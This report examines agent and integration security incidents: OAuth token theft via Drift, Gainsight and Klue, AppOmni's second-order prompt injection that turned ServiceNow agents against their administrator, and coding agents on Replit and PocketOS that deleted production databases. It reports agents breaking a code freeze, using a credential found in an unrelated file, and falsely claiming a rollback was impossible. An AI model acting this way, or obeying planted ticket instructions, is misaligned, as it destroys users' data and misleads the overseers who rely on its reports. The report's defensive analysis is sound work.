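- Customers who had connected Drift to a service with an API key had to revoke the key themselves, inside that service.

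Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, four weeks after the first thefts, and restored it on 16 September. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account and reconnected each one with new credentials.

Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) argues for common standards that would let services warn each other about a stolen token and revoke it everywhere at once. Okta sells log-in and identity software, so it has an interest in promoting such standards, but they would have shortened the clean-up. They would not have protected Cloudflare's records, because nobody had detected the theft by 17 August and there was no warning to pass on.

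### Which remedies would have changed the timeline

OAuth normally uses refresh tokens alongside access tokens, and anyone holding a refresh token can use it to obtain new access tokens. The attackers had both. Salesforce recommends that access tokens expire after 15 minutes and refresh tokens after 90 days or less, but the 15-minute limit does little against an attacker who can keep renewing access. In an older edition of Salesforce's *Manage OAuth Access Policies for a Connected App*, refresh tokens stay valid by default until someone revokes them.

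If the attackers had stolen only access tokens, a new 15-minute token would have lasted long enough for their final session at Cloudflare, which took 3 minutes and 55 seconds from log-in to the end of the export. If they had used each stolen token immediately, and tokens were equally likely to be at any point in their 15 minutes, about 74% would have had enough time left. The attackers would have had to give up their five days of looking around, but they could probably have done without them.

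A stricter rule makes each refresh token usable only once, after which Salesforce cancels it and issues a new one. Under that rule, the stolen copies would have failed if Drift had renewed first. Otherwise, Drift's connections would have started breaking at many customers, and Salesloft might have noticed the theft well before 17 August. But an intruder who was still inside Drift's systems could have copied the new tokens too.

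Zscaler stopped using Drift in July but left its token active until the end of August. Automatically expiring unused tokens might have protected the company. With a 30-day limit, the token would have expired before the campaign began only if it was last used before 9 July, and any renewal by Drift's servers would have restarted the 30 days.

**Binding a token to its client** is the remedy with the best evidence, because Okta had a simple version of it in place. The attackers tried one of Okta's Drift tokens, but Salesforce refused them because Okta had limited access to approved IP addresses. Okta found the attempts only when it searched its logs after hearing about the breach, so the control did not depend on anyone noticing the attack. The same setting would have stopped the 12 August log-in at Cloudflare.

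Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is a more exact method. It ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the program that requested it, so a thief who copies the token without the key cannot use it. Both methods might have failed here because the attackers had been inside Drift's own AWS account. Calls sent from there might have come from an approved address, and the attackers could have stolen any keys stored next to the tokens.

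Address limits are also tedious to maintain. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that setting them up can take days or weeks of testing and needs help from each vendor. Some vendors tell customers to relax the limits. Conga, which makes document-signing software, does so for its Salesforce connection because its own address varies, and it also tells customers to keep its refresh token valid until revoked.

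**Narrower permissions.** The attackers could copy Cloudflare's support cases because Drift's account could read them. If the account had only been able to create new cases, the export on 17 August would have returned nothing. A chatbot that recognises returning customers needs to read some data, but it is hard to see why it would need the text of every old case. Sophos (2025) went further and ran Drift with no direct connection to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Limiting permissions is the most reliable remedy if an attacker gets past every other check, because it doesn't depend on telling Drift from an impostor.

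**Limits on bulk export.** Cloudflare's attackers read the API limits and still completed their export, so the limits were too loose to stop it. A tighter limit could have greatly reduced the loss. For example, if a company with 500,000 support cases let its chatbot's account read only 1,000 a day, attackers with access from 12 to 20 August, about eight days, would get roughly 8,000 cases, or 1.6%. As with the retailer's refunds, the limit has to apply to the total number of records read. If it applied only to each request, a script could take everything in 250 requests of 2,000 records each.

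Neither Cloudflare nor Google describes a company that a daily cap protected, so the case for a cap rests on arithmetic. IP address restrictions stopped a real attempt, so they were the better choice for a company that could make only one change before August 2025. However, a cap would also limit an integration that malfunctioned without an attacker.

### Gainsight, Klue and the new rules

Attackers soon repeated the method. From late October 2025, they stole tokens from Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, and had access to the tokens of more than 200 organisations. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that Okta's controls protected the company again. Gainsight, like Drift, had declared its address ranges in advance, so other customers could also have limited token use to those addresses.

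The closest case of 2026 is the breach of Klue, a service that collects information about a company's competitors. According to Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026), the attackers got in through a credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never removed. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, saw the earliest activity on 11 June. Klue noticed strange connections and removed access to Salesforce on 12 June, then revoked all its customers' OAuth credentials on 13 June. Salesforce disabled the connection from its side on 17 June (Salesforce, 2026).

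Klue reacted within about a day and a half, compared with 12 days for Drift, but the attackers still had enough time. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, reports that more than a dozen organisations, including several security companies, confirmed that they were affected. It lists Slack, Google Drive, Zoom and SharePoint among the services whose tokens the attackers stole. FINRA and Datadog identify the attackers as a group called Icarus, but SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the Drift, Gainsight and Klue thefts to ShinyHunters.

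The Klue attackers again used Python scripts, and this time the number of requests was a useful signal. Salesforce limited each request to 2,000 records, so the scripts had to send a new request for each batch. Datadog also saw spikes in failed requests, some because the script requested too much at once and others because the account lacked permission. A working integration would rarely produce such errors.

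Salesforce has since tightened its rules for partners whose apps run at more than two customers. *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* requires them to use single-use refresh tokens, expire tokens left unused for 30 days, restrict token renewal to a list of approved addresses, and protect the step in which a customer first approves a connection. The deadline was 11 May 2026, a month before the Klue attack. But Lightico (2026), a Salesforce partner, told its customers that enforcement would come by 25 June, and Docusign (2026) was still rolling out the changes in early August. The attackers renewed tokens in some of the Klue thefts, which suggests that the address list was not in force there, unless they renewed them from Klue's own systems.

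If these rules had been in force during the Drift breach, the attackers could not have used a stolen refresh token from their own servers. But Salesforce checks this address list when a client renews a token, not when it requests data. A stolen access token would therefore still have worked from anywhere until it expired, unless the customer had set its own address limits. Salesforce had announced that it would make such limits mandatory for customers, but now only recommends them.

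Other companies have also made partial changes. Shopify's *Expiring offline access tokens required for new public apps starting April 1st* requires new public apps on the shopping platform to use tokens that expire, but lets existing apps keep tokens that don't. Microsoft added near-real-time monitoring of connected apps to one of its security products in July 2026, according to SC Media. Token theft has continued. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that attackers were stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", or running language models at the victim's expense.

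## ServiceNow's assistant: when one agent asks another to act

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni showed how someone with a low-level ServiceNow account could use an administrator's permissions by leaving text where an AI agent would read it. This method required no theft, whereas the attackers in the Drift breach had to steal tokens before they could use someone else's permissions.

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to run help desks and other internal services. Its AI assistant, Now Assist, includes agents that read, sort and update support tickets. Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's security research at the time, ran the attack on test accounts. The AI Agent Index, an academic catalogue of AI agents, lists it as risk research rather than an incident. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding because it launched a monitoring product for ServiceNow's agents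 the same month (AppOmni, 2025), but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour.

### A ticket with instructions in it

Costello set up several agents that only an administrator could use. One, the "sorting agent", read support tickets and summarised them so that staff could categorise them. Another, the "record agent", could read, create and update ticket records. Costello then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. This user filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that opened it.

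When the administrator asked for help with the ticket, the sorting agent treated the planted instructions as part of its task. It lacked the tools to carry them out, so the platform brought in the record agent. The contents of a restricted ticket ended up in the ordinary user's own ticket, where that user could read them.

Prompt injection means putting instructions into text that a language model will read. AppOmni calls this attack "second-order" because the attacker leaves the text in a record and somebody else's agent reads it later. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send the contents of records out by e-mail.

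### How the agents found each other

Three conditions had to hold before one agent could enlist another, and all three held by default. The language model had to support agent discovery, and both available models did. The agents had to be on the same team, and ServiceNow automatically grouped agents deployed to the same chat channel into one team. Each agent also had to be "discoverable", and publishing an agent made it so.

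A background component called the AiA ReAct Engine manages the flow of information and assigns tasks. When the engine needs another agent, a second background component, the Orchestrator, searches the team for the most suitable discoverable one. The administrator did not have to connect the sorting agent to the record agent, or even know that they could work together.

A separate setting determines whether a tool runs autonomously or in supervised mode, where the user reviews each action before it happens. The attack worked only because the tools were autonomous. ServiceNow also has an override that makes all of an agent's tools autonomous if any one of them is. It is off by default, so marking the dangerous tools as supervised protects a customer unless someone has turned the override on.

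### Whose permissions the second agent used

Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the person who started the interaction, unless someone configures them otherwise. The sorting agent and the record agent therefore both used the administrator's permissions. In this test the two agents differed in their tools, not their permissions, although TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones.

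The table follows the permissions through the test.

| Step | Permissions in use | Check that passed | What no check established |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker files a ticket | Attacker's | This user may create tickets | Whether the text contains instructions (the filter was on, but the attack still worked) |
| The administrator asks for help with the ticket | Administrator's | The administrator may use the sorting agent | Nothing relevant; this request is genuine |
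| The sorting agent reads the ticket | Administrator's | The administrator may read it | Whether the instructions came from the administrator |
| The platform picks the record agent | Administrator's | It is discoverable and on the same team | Whether sorting a ticket requires an agent that edits records |
| An agent reads the restricted ticket | Administrator's | The administrator may read it | Whether the task involves this ticket |
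| The record agent copies the text into the attacker's ticket | Administrator's | The administrator may edit it | Whether everyone who can open this ticket may see the text |
| The attacker opens the ticket | Attacker's | Users may read their own tickets | Where the new text came from |

This is the same confused deputy weakness as in the refund example, but here the privileges are an administrator's. The program is a "deputy" because it acts for others with privileges the attacker lacks, and "confused" because it can't reliably distinguish the instructions of the person it serves from anyone else's.

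A company has to run each agent either as its user or under the agent's own identity, and an attacker can exploit both. Running each agent as its user prevents the simplest version of the problem. If the attacker had asked the record agent directly for the restricted ticket, the platform would have applied the attacker's own permissions and refused. The attacker instead waits for an administrator to use the agents, which then run with the administrator's permissions. The retailer's refund agent has its own identity, so it never uses an administrator's permissions, but an attacker who steers the support agent can still reach its payments.

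ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello also told The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", not a bug. ServiceNow is right in that every permission check worked correctly. But the defaults apply to every customer, and a warning in the documentation protects only those who read it and change their settings. Separating agents into teams by default would have been safer, though it would have made them less useful on the first day.

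### Audit logs that look legitimate

ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* uses the term "user impersonation" for running tools as the logged-in user, and says it aids transparent logging and accountability. In Costello's test, a log entry naming the administrator would correctly show whose permissions the agent used, but would point an investigator towards the wrong person.

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describes an imagined case with the same problem. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents start to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts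 under a trusted identity, the audit log looks legitimate and the organisation takes longer to notice.

The borrowed authority belongs to a person in ServiceNow's case and to the agent itself in the procurement case. In both cases, every log entry can be accurate. The procurement agent did approve the payment and had permission to do so. But an investigator needs the text or tool output that led to the approval, which an ordinary access log does not record.

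AppOmni suggests comparing the original task with the tools that agents went on to use. If a request to sort one ticket ends with an agent reading a second ticket and rewriting the first, the sequence is suspicious even though each call looks normal. The comparison requires a trace of the whole workflow, including the hand-off between agents.

### Narrowing permissions at each hand-off

The administrator could read and edit every ticket, but sorting one ticket requires very little of that. A safer system would reduce the permissions each time one agent passes work to another. If P is the set of things the user may do, and L₁ and L₂ are the limits set for the first and second agents, then the second agent may do only what appears in all three sets:

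permissions after two hand-offs = P ∩ L₁ ∩ L₂

Suppose L₁ allows the sorting agent to read the attacker's ticket and set its category, and L₂ allows the record agent to read and edit any ticket. Their overlap allows only reading that one ticket and setting its category. The record agent can't open the restricted ticket or write to the description field, so both steps of the attack fail.

The company has to set the limit, L₁, before the sorting agent reads anything untrusted, either with a rule for each type of task or with a planning step that sees only the user's request. If the agent's model writes L₁ after reading the ticket, the planted text can influence the limit too. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for applying existing internet standards to agents, includes such a planning step but does not explain how to do it. Working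 that out is probably the hardest part, because people give agents tasks in ordinary language and rarely list the records involved.

Strict narrowing also doesn't fit every workflow. At the retailer, the support agent and the refund agent have no permissions in common, so strict narrowing would block every refund. The retailer could instead attach a tighter limit to each request. A cap of £32 would have blocked the mistaken £64 refund, but the retailer would have to base it on something more reliable than the vague message that caused the mistake, such as a form on which the customer selects the broken kettle.

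ServiceNow's customers can reduce the risk by splitting agents into small teams, each with only the agents that one kind of task requires. If the sorting agent and the record agent had been on separate teams, the sorting agent could not have enlisted the record agent. AppOmni acknowledges that a successful attack could still use any tools the team has.

### Checking authority at the moment of action

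Agents can also rely on outdated permissions. In another hypothetical case from the agencies, a customer support agent stores the access decisions made when it started up and keeps using them. An attacker takes over the agent's scheduling component, uses account functions that should require a new check each time, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend verifying identity and permission at every request, through one central service that makes the access decisions.

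This would have done little in the ServiceNow case. The test would have passed such checks however recent they were, because the administrator was allowed to read one ticket and edit the other. The system also needed to check whether the administrator had asked for these actions, which supervised mode can do. A prompt about copying text from an unrelated ticket would at least give the administrator a chance to refuse. AppOmni recommends supervised mode for every tool that can change records or send e-mail, and expects it to reduce the risk drastically, though that depends on the administrator reading the prompt.

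Supervised mode works because ServiceNow controls both the prompt and the database. When an agent calls another company's service, that service can't verify whether the agent asked anyone for approval. Kasselman and colleagues therefore argue that approval has to go through the authorization server, which issues tokens, and that a confirmation on the agent's own screen should not count as authorization.

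DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, describes an early proposal that would let the receiving service demand approval itself. Suppose an agent with a valid token tries to send a $5,000 wire transfer:

1. The bank's service refuses and returns a signed description of the transfer.
2. The agent passes the description on. If the agent changes it, the signature no longer matches.
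3. The authorization server works out who has to approve, which may be the user or a compliance department, and asks them.
4. If they agree, the server issues a token for that specific transfer.
5. The agent tries again, and the bank's service checks that the token matches the transfer it described.

A misled agent cannot describe the transfer as something harmless, because the description comes from the bank. The approver still has to notice that the transfer is wrong.

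### Tokens that name the user and the agent

A service can apply stricter rules to agents only if it can detect that an agent is calling. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard, distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a user. In impersonation, the program receives a token that makes it indistinguishable from the user, while in delegation the token names both the user and the program.

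To get a delegated token, a program sends the authorization server one token that identifies the user and another that identifies the program that will act. The server checks both, applies the company's rules and issues a new token. The following simplified tokens are invented, but use the standard's field names. The first is the administrator's own:

```
{
  "sub":   "admin@example.com",
  "aud":   "help-desk",
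  "scope": "read-all-tickets edit-all-tickets",
  "exp":   "10:30"
}
```

The second is what the record agent might hold after the administrator's request has passed through the sorting agent:

```
{
  "sub":   "admin@example.com",
  "aud":   "ticket-database",
  "scope": "read-ticket-2 set-category-ticket-2",
  "exp":   "10:01",
  "act": {
    "sub": "record-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "sorting-agent" }
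  }
}
```

The "sub" field at the top still names the administrator, whose authority the agents are using. The "aud" field names the service that should accept the token, "scope" lists what the token permits, and "exp" gives its expiry time. The new "act" field names the current actor, here the record agent, and the "act" inside it names the previous agent. The database can now allow the administrator to edit a ticket but forbid the record agent from doing so on the administrator's behalf.

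The standard does not require a company to narrow the scope. A company could follow it correctly and still give the record agent all of the administrator's permissions, along with an accurate "act" field. That would improve the log but would not stop the attack.

The standard by Jones and colleagues lets a service base its decision on the current actor, but treats any earlier actors as information only. The database may therefore refuse a request because it comes from the record agent, but not because it came through the sorting agent. A complete and truthful chain would run from the administrator to the sorting agent to the record agent. The attacker would not appear in the token, because the planted text was only data that an agent read.

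An optional field called "may_act", which lists in advance who may act for the user, would have been more useful here. If the administrator's token had listed only the sorting agent, the authorization server could have refused to issue a token to the record agent. The drawback is that agents can no longer enlist whichever other agent seems suitable, which was the purpose of agent discovery.

If something goes wrong, cancelling the original token does not automatically cancel the tokens derived from it through token exchange, so companies mostly have to rely on the derived tokens expiring quickly. The example token in the standard lasts 60 seconds, which is long enough for the eight-second refund workflow to finish.

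### What mutual authentication proves

The agencies recommend that agents authenticate each other on every call using mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption behind secure websites, where normally only the website proves its identity. In mutual TLS, both sides present a certificate and prove that they hold the matching secret key. The refund agent could then check that a request came from the support agent's software.

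Both agents in Costello's test were genuine, so mutual TLS between them would have succeeded, and the record agent would have received an authenticated request to do something the administrator never wanted. Authentication proves who is calling, but not that the caller's instructions came from the right person or that the caller interpreted them correctly. A request made by mistake, such as the £64 refund, also passes.

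Even an agent's proof of identity can be lost before its request arrives. Companies often place gateways or load balancers between their services, and Kasselman and colleagues point out that these end one encrypted connection and start another. The receiving agent then authenticates the gateway instead of the agent that sent the request. Signing each message solves this, because the signature travels with the request. Signatures also give investigators better evidence than mutual TLS, which the agencies recommend so that agents can't later deny their calls. Both ends of a TLS connection share the keys that protect the data, so a recording of it doesn't prove to an outsider which side wrote what.

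Kasselman and colleagues add that the language model should never have access to the agent's credentials, a rule that is easier to follow. Planted text then can't make the model reveal them. But Costello's attack didn't need the credentials, because the platform supplied the permissions.

### Current practice

Many connections that agents use can't carry any of this information. IAMDevBox, in *IETF AIMS*, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers for MCP, the protocol that links agents to tools. The analysis found that 53% relied on static API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. It covered published code, including projects that may have few users, so it doesn't show what large companies run. A static key is a long password with no field for a user or an acting agent, and it usually works until someone replaces it. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an "antipattern" for agent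 identity.

Agents from other companies can call ServiceNow's agents through A2A, the protocol for communication between agents. They can use the same OAuth credential or API key to look up an agent and to run it. Customers can control separately who may discover or invoke an agent and what data it can reach. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* also list e-mail alerts for anomalies in agent behaviour. These alerts may help a customer notice an attack, but they arrive after the agent has acted.

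### Work on standards in 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has more proposals for agents than it can handle. At a June meeting of its OAuth group, George Fletcher presented 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, found and sorted with Claude. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record another participant complaining that people were proposing solutions without agreeing on the problem. Fletcher argued that agents need a more capable way to express delegation than the "sub" and "act" fields.

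Several drafts try to provide a verifiable record of delegation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, object that the "act" field records who acted at each step but not what limits applied. They also object that the authorization server writes this field without cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose common rules for preserving and checking the chain when tokens are exchanged.

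The drafts also differ on where to name the agent. Kasselman and colleagues put it in the "client_id" field, which identifies the software registered with the authorization server. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that this fails when one registration covers several agents, and names the agent in "act" instead. Sub-agents make the problem worse. According to the minutes of a July meeting of WIMSE, the IETF's group on software identity, one speaker described sub-agents that use their orchestrator's credentials, so that every request seems to come from the orchestrator. Another participant replied that OAuth already has ways to prevent credential sharing.

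Some of this work has moved forward. WIMSE adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and by September had replaced it with its own version. DeCock reports that the IETF's leadership approved a method called identity chaining, in which one company's authorization server issues a short-lived grant and another company's server exchanges it for an access token that its own services accept. The receiving company learns who originally authorised the request and what they were allowed to do.

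The OpenID Foundation, which maintains related standards for logging in, is working on revocation. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile lets services alert each other immediately when a session or credential is no longer valid, the kind of warning Okta called for after the Drift breach. Members were due to vote by 10 October on a stricter version meant to make different companies' products work together. The foundation is also considering AAuth, a new protocol by Dick Hardt, who told the June meeting that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents. Flanagan notes in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026) that a different proposal, which would extend OAuth, is also called AAuth.

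Auditing is further behind. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit systems often record isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what to whom, or what the user intended. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the IETF held a session on the subject at its November meeting in San Francisco.

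A company that wants to prevent Costello's attack can't wait for these drafts, and most of them wouldn't prevent it. McGuinness explicitly leaves each company to decide whether a particular agent may act for a particular user. ServiceNow customers can already make that decision by choosing which agents share a team and which tools run only under supervision.

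## Coding agents that deleted production databases

An agent can also misuse valid permissions when no attacker has planted instructions. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted the live records of an app it was helping to build on Replit, a platform where people create software by describing it in a chat. In April 2026, another coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that provides reservation and payment software to car rental businesses. Both agents destroyed production data, the live records a business depends on. Programmers normally test changes on a separate development or staging copy.

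### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* explains that development and live use shared a single database, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent could write to that database, so it needed no special credential to reach the live records. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the program, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so it depended on the agent heeding the warnings.

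The agent then reported that the database looked empty. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent as saying it had "panicked" and run `npm run db:push` without permission. Developers commonly use this command to make a database's structure match the program's code, but it can also delete tables. By the agent's count, the live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies were gone. The agent's account doesn't fully explain the loss. The command can't have emptied a database that was already empty, so either the agent's queries had missed records that still existed or an earlier step had deleted them.

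SaaStr's account doesn't give the time the command ran, so the time from the first wrong step to the loss is unknown. Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin got the data back. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025) pointed out that Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback covers database changes.

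NDTV (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July and said the company had started to separate development and production databases automatically. Replit also announced simpler restores, agent access to its documentation, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can now read a copy of the production database but cannot modify the original.

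### PocketOS, April 2026

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the deletion. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April it was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it came across a credential that didn't match. It then took these steps:

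1. It looked for another credential and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task.
2. It used the token to ask Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume, which is a kind of virtual disk.
3. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything. He says the deletion took nine seconds. Within ten minutes he had contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

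Railway had recovered the data by Monday. Cooper said the recovery took about 30 minutes once engineers began work, according to TechRound's *Claude AI deleting company database*. If so, almost all of the wait came before they started.

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains that customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while the API deleted it at once. Railway already knew about the difference. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer had used the same API command on the wrong production volume. A Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent. After PocketOS, Railway extended the 48-hour period to the API, delayed the deletion of backups too, and promised to make each token's permissions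 clearer.

### Confirmed facts and the agents' explanations

Much of what people repeat about these two cases comes from the agents themselves. Crane and Railway both published the request that deleted PocketOS's volume, which is the closest thing to a log entry in either case.

| Claim | Who made it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted production data | Lemkin and the agent | Masad confirmed it |
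| It ran `db:push` after the database looked empty | The agent | Lemkin repeats it, but the order of events is unclear |
| Rollback was impossible | The agent | False, since Lemkin recovered the data |
| A single request deleted PocketOS's volume | Crane | Railway published the same request |
| The token gave access to the whole account | Crane | Railway confirmed it |
| The deletion took nine seconds | Crane | Railway's account gives no duration |
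| The agent guessed that only staging data would go | The agent | None |
| The recent backups were gone | Crane | Railway had off-site copies |

Crane calls the agent's explanation a confession, but a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, based on the conversation, and it may not match what caused the action. The agent wrote that it had broken an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks. The deletion didn't break that rule, because Git tracks versions of code and has no command for deleting a storage volume. Crane says the project also had its own safety rules. Written instructions failed to stop the agent in both cases, and he is right that a company can't rely on them as its only protection.

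### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, looked for more cases like these on behalf of Cyera, a data security company. They gathered 7,246 public reports dated September 2023 to May 2026 from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online forums. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant ones and sort them into groups, then reviewed the results by hand. That left 344 cases that mattered to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system had harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

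The three main categories contain 59 cases of broken or missing access controls, 22 of exposed data and 137 of "real-world damage". They add up to 218, which matches neither of the totals, 188 and 344, and Halamish and Tokarev don't say whether a case can be counted twice. The 137 damage cases comprise 65 deletions, 30 service disruptions, 23 cases of silently corrupted data and 19 financial losses.

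Some entries, such as robotaxis that stopped with passengers inside, don't fit the subject well. Others are based on a single user's complaint on a public forum. The PocketOS entry lists some data as permanently lost, as it appeared to be before Railway recovered it. Three supposedly separate incidents each produced a bill of exactly $47,000, so one story may have been counted more than once.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a steep rise from December. They attribute the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible, but people may also have become more likely to post about failures. Cyera benefits commercially from a large number, but the true number could be even larger because companies rarely publicise their own mistakes. It seems safe to conclude that agents have deleted things in many places, but the collection can't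 give a failure rate because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident.

### Nine seconds against five minutes

People can prevent a destructive action only if they act before the harm becomes permanent:

detection time + decision time + intervention time < time until the harm is permanent

Suppose an alert goes off as soon as an agent starts a nine-second deletion, and an analyst takes five minutes to read it, decide to stop the agent and do so. The analyst is 291 seconds too late. Halving the response time still leaves the analyst 141 seconds late. Five minutes is also optimistic, given that the ten analysts in the earlier example had time to open only about 8% of their alerts.

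Even a nine-second response might be too slow. The PocketOS agent sent one request, and once Railway had accepted it, cancelling the token would not have stopped the deletion. Only a control that acted before the request, or inside Railway's system, could have done so.

The agent's first wrong step was arguably searching unrelated files for a token, and an alarm on that search would have given people more time to respond before the deletion. But Crane doesn't say how long the search took or whether his nine seconds include it, so it's unclear how much more time they would have had. Coding agents also read unrelated files all the time, so many of these alarms would probably be false.

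It is much easier to lengthen the time until the harm is permanent. Railway's 48-hour delay is 576 times as long as the five-minute response. With that delay in place, Crane could have undone the deletion when he noticed it ten minutes later.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A late response is more likely to help when damage builds up gradually, though people can still waste the extra time. Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an error in ordinary trading software, with no AI agent involved. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the facts in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

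Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. Before that day, a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. The old function no longer kept count of the shares it had bought or sold, so it kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

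Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error. Those 89 minutes should have been enough time to respond, but the company hadn't designed the messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

Once the market opened, senior staff saw the unwanted positions growing. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account where the trades appeared also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect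 a faulty system from the market.

If Knight's losses had accumulated evenly, they would have grown by about $10 million a minute. An analyst who stopped the router after five minutes would then have limited the loss to roughly $51 million, saving about $409 million. At PocketOS, a five-minute response would not have prevented any of the loss.

An automated system could have done far better than the analyst. The account that received the trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could stop new orders. By the end, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales. At the average pace of trading, the positions would have passed $2 million in under a second.

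### Keeping production credentials away from the agent

A company can prevent deletions, even without monitoring, by never giving the agent a credential that can delete live data. Replit now works this way, but the agent can't make legitimate corrections to live data either. In *Go back to unified Database*, a Replit user called ericgurr asked how to get the old shared database back because the agent could no longer fix errors in live data. He ended up planning to make the fixes by hand. Another user complained, in *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, that the agent kept confusing the two databases and saved work where it would never reach the live app.

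Separating the development and production databases does not fully protect production data. When a Replit user publishes a new version, changes to the structure of the development database carry over to production. If the agent has renamed a column and the user fails to confirm the new name, Replit deletes the column's data. Replit flags such changes and waits for approval, but this protection again depends on a person.

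PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but it didn't help because a file contained a token with access to everything. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane told critics, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. An agent effectively has every permission it can find on the machine where it runs. Crane complained that Railway's tokens all had full powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the steps for creating a token made it easiest to grant too much access. Using narrow tokens means creating, storing and replacing more of them, which is probably why people choose broad ones.

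### Ways to undo a deletion

Delayed deletion uses more storage and is somewhat less convenient. Under a 48-hour rule, a company that creates and deletes 100 one-gigabyte test databases a day would always be storing 200 gigabytes of unwanted data. Erasing a customer's personal data on request would also take two days longer. And 48 hours is short for a business that closes at weekends, because a volume deleted at 5 p.m. on Friday would be gone at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone came back to work. Replit gives users seven days to restore a production database after removing it.

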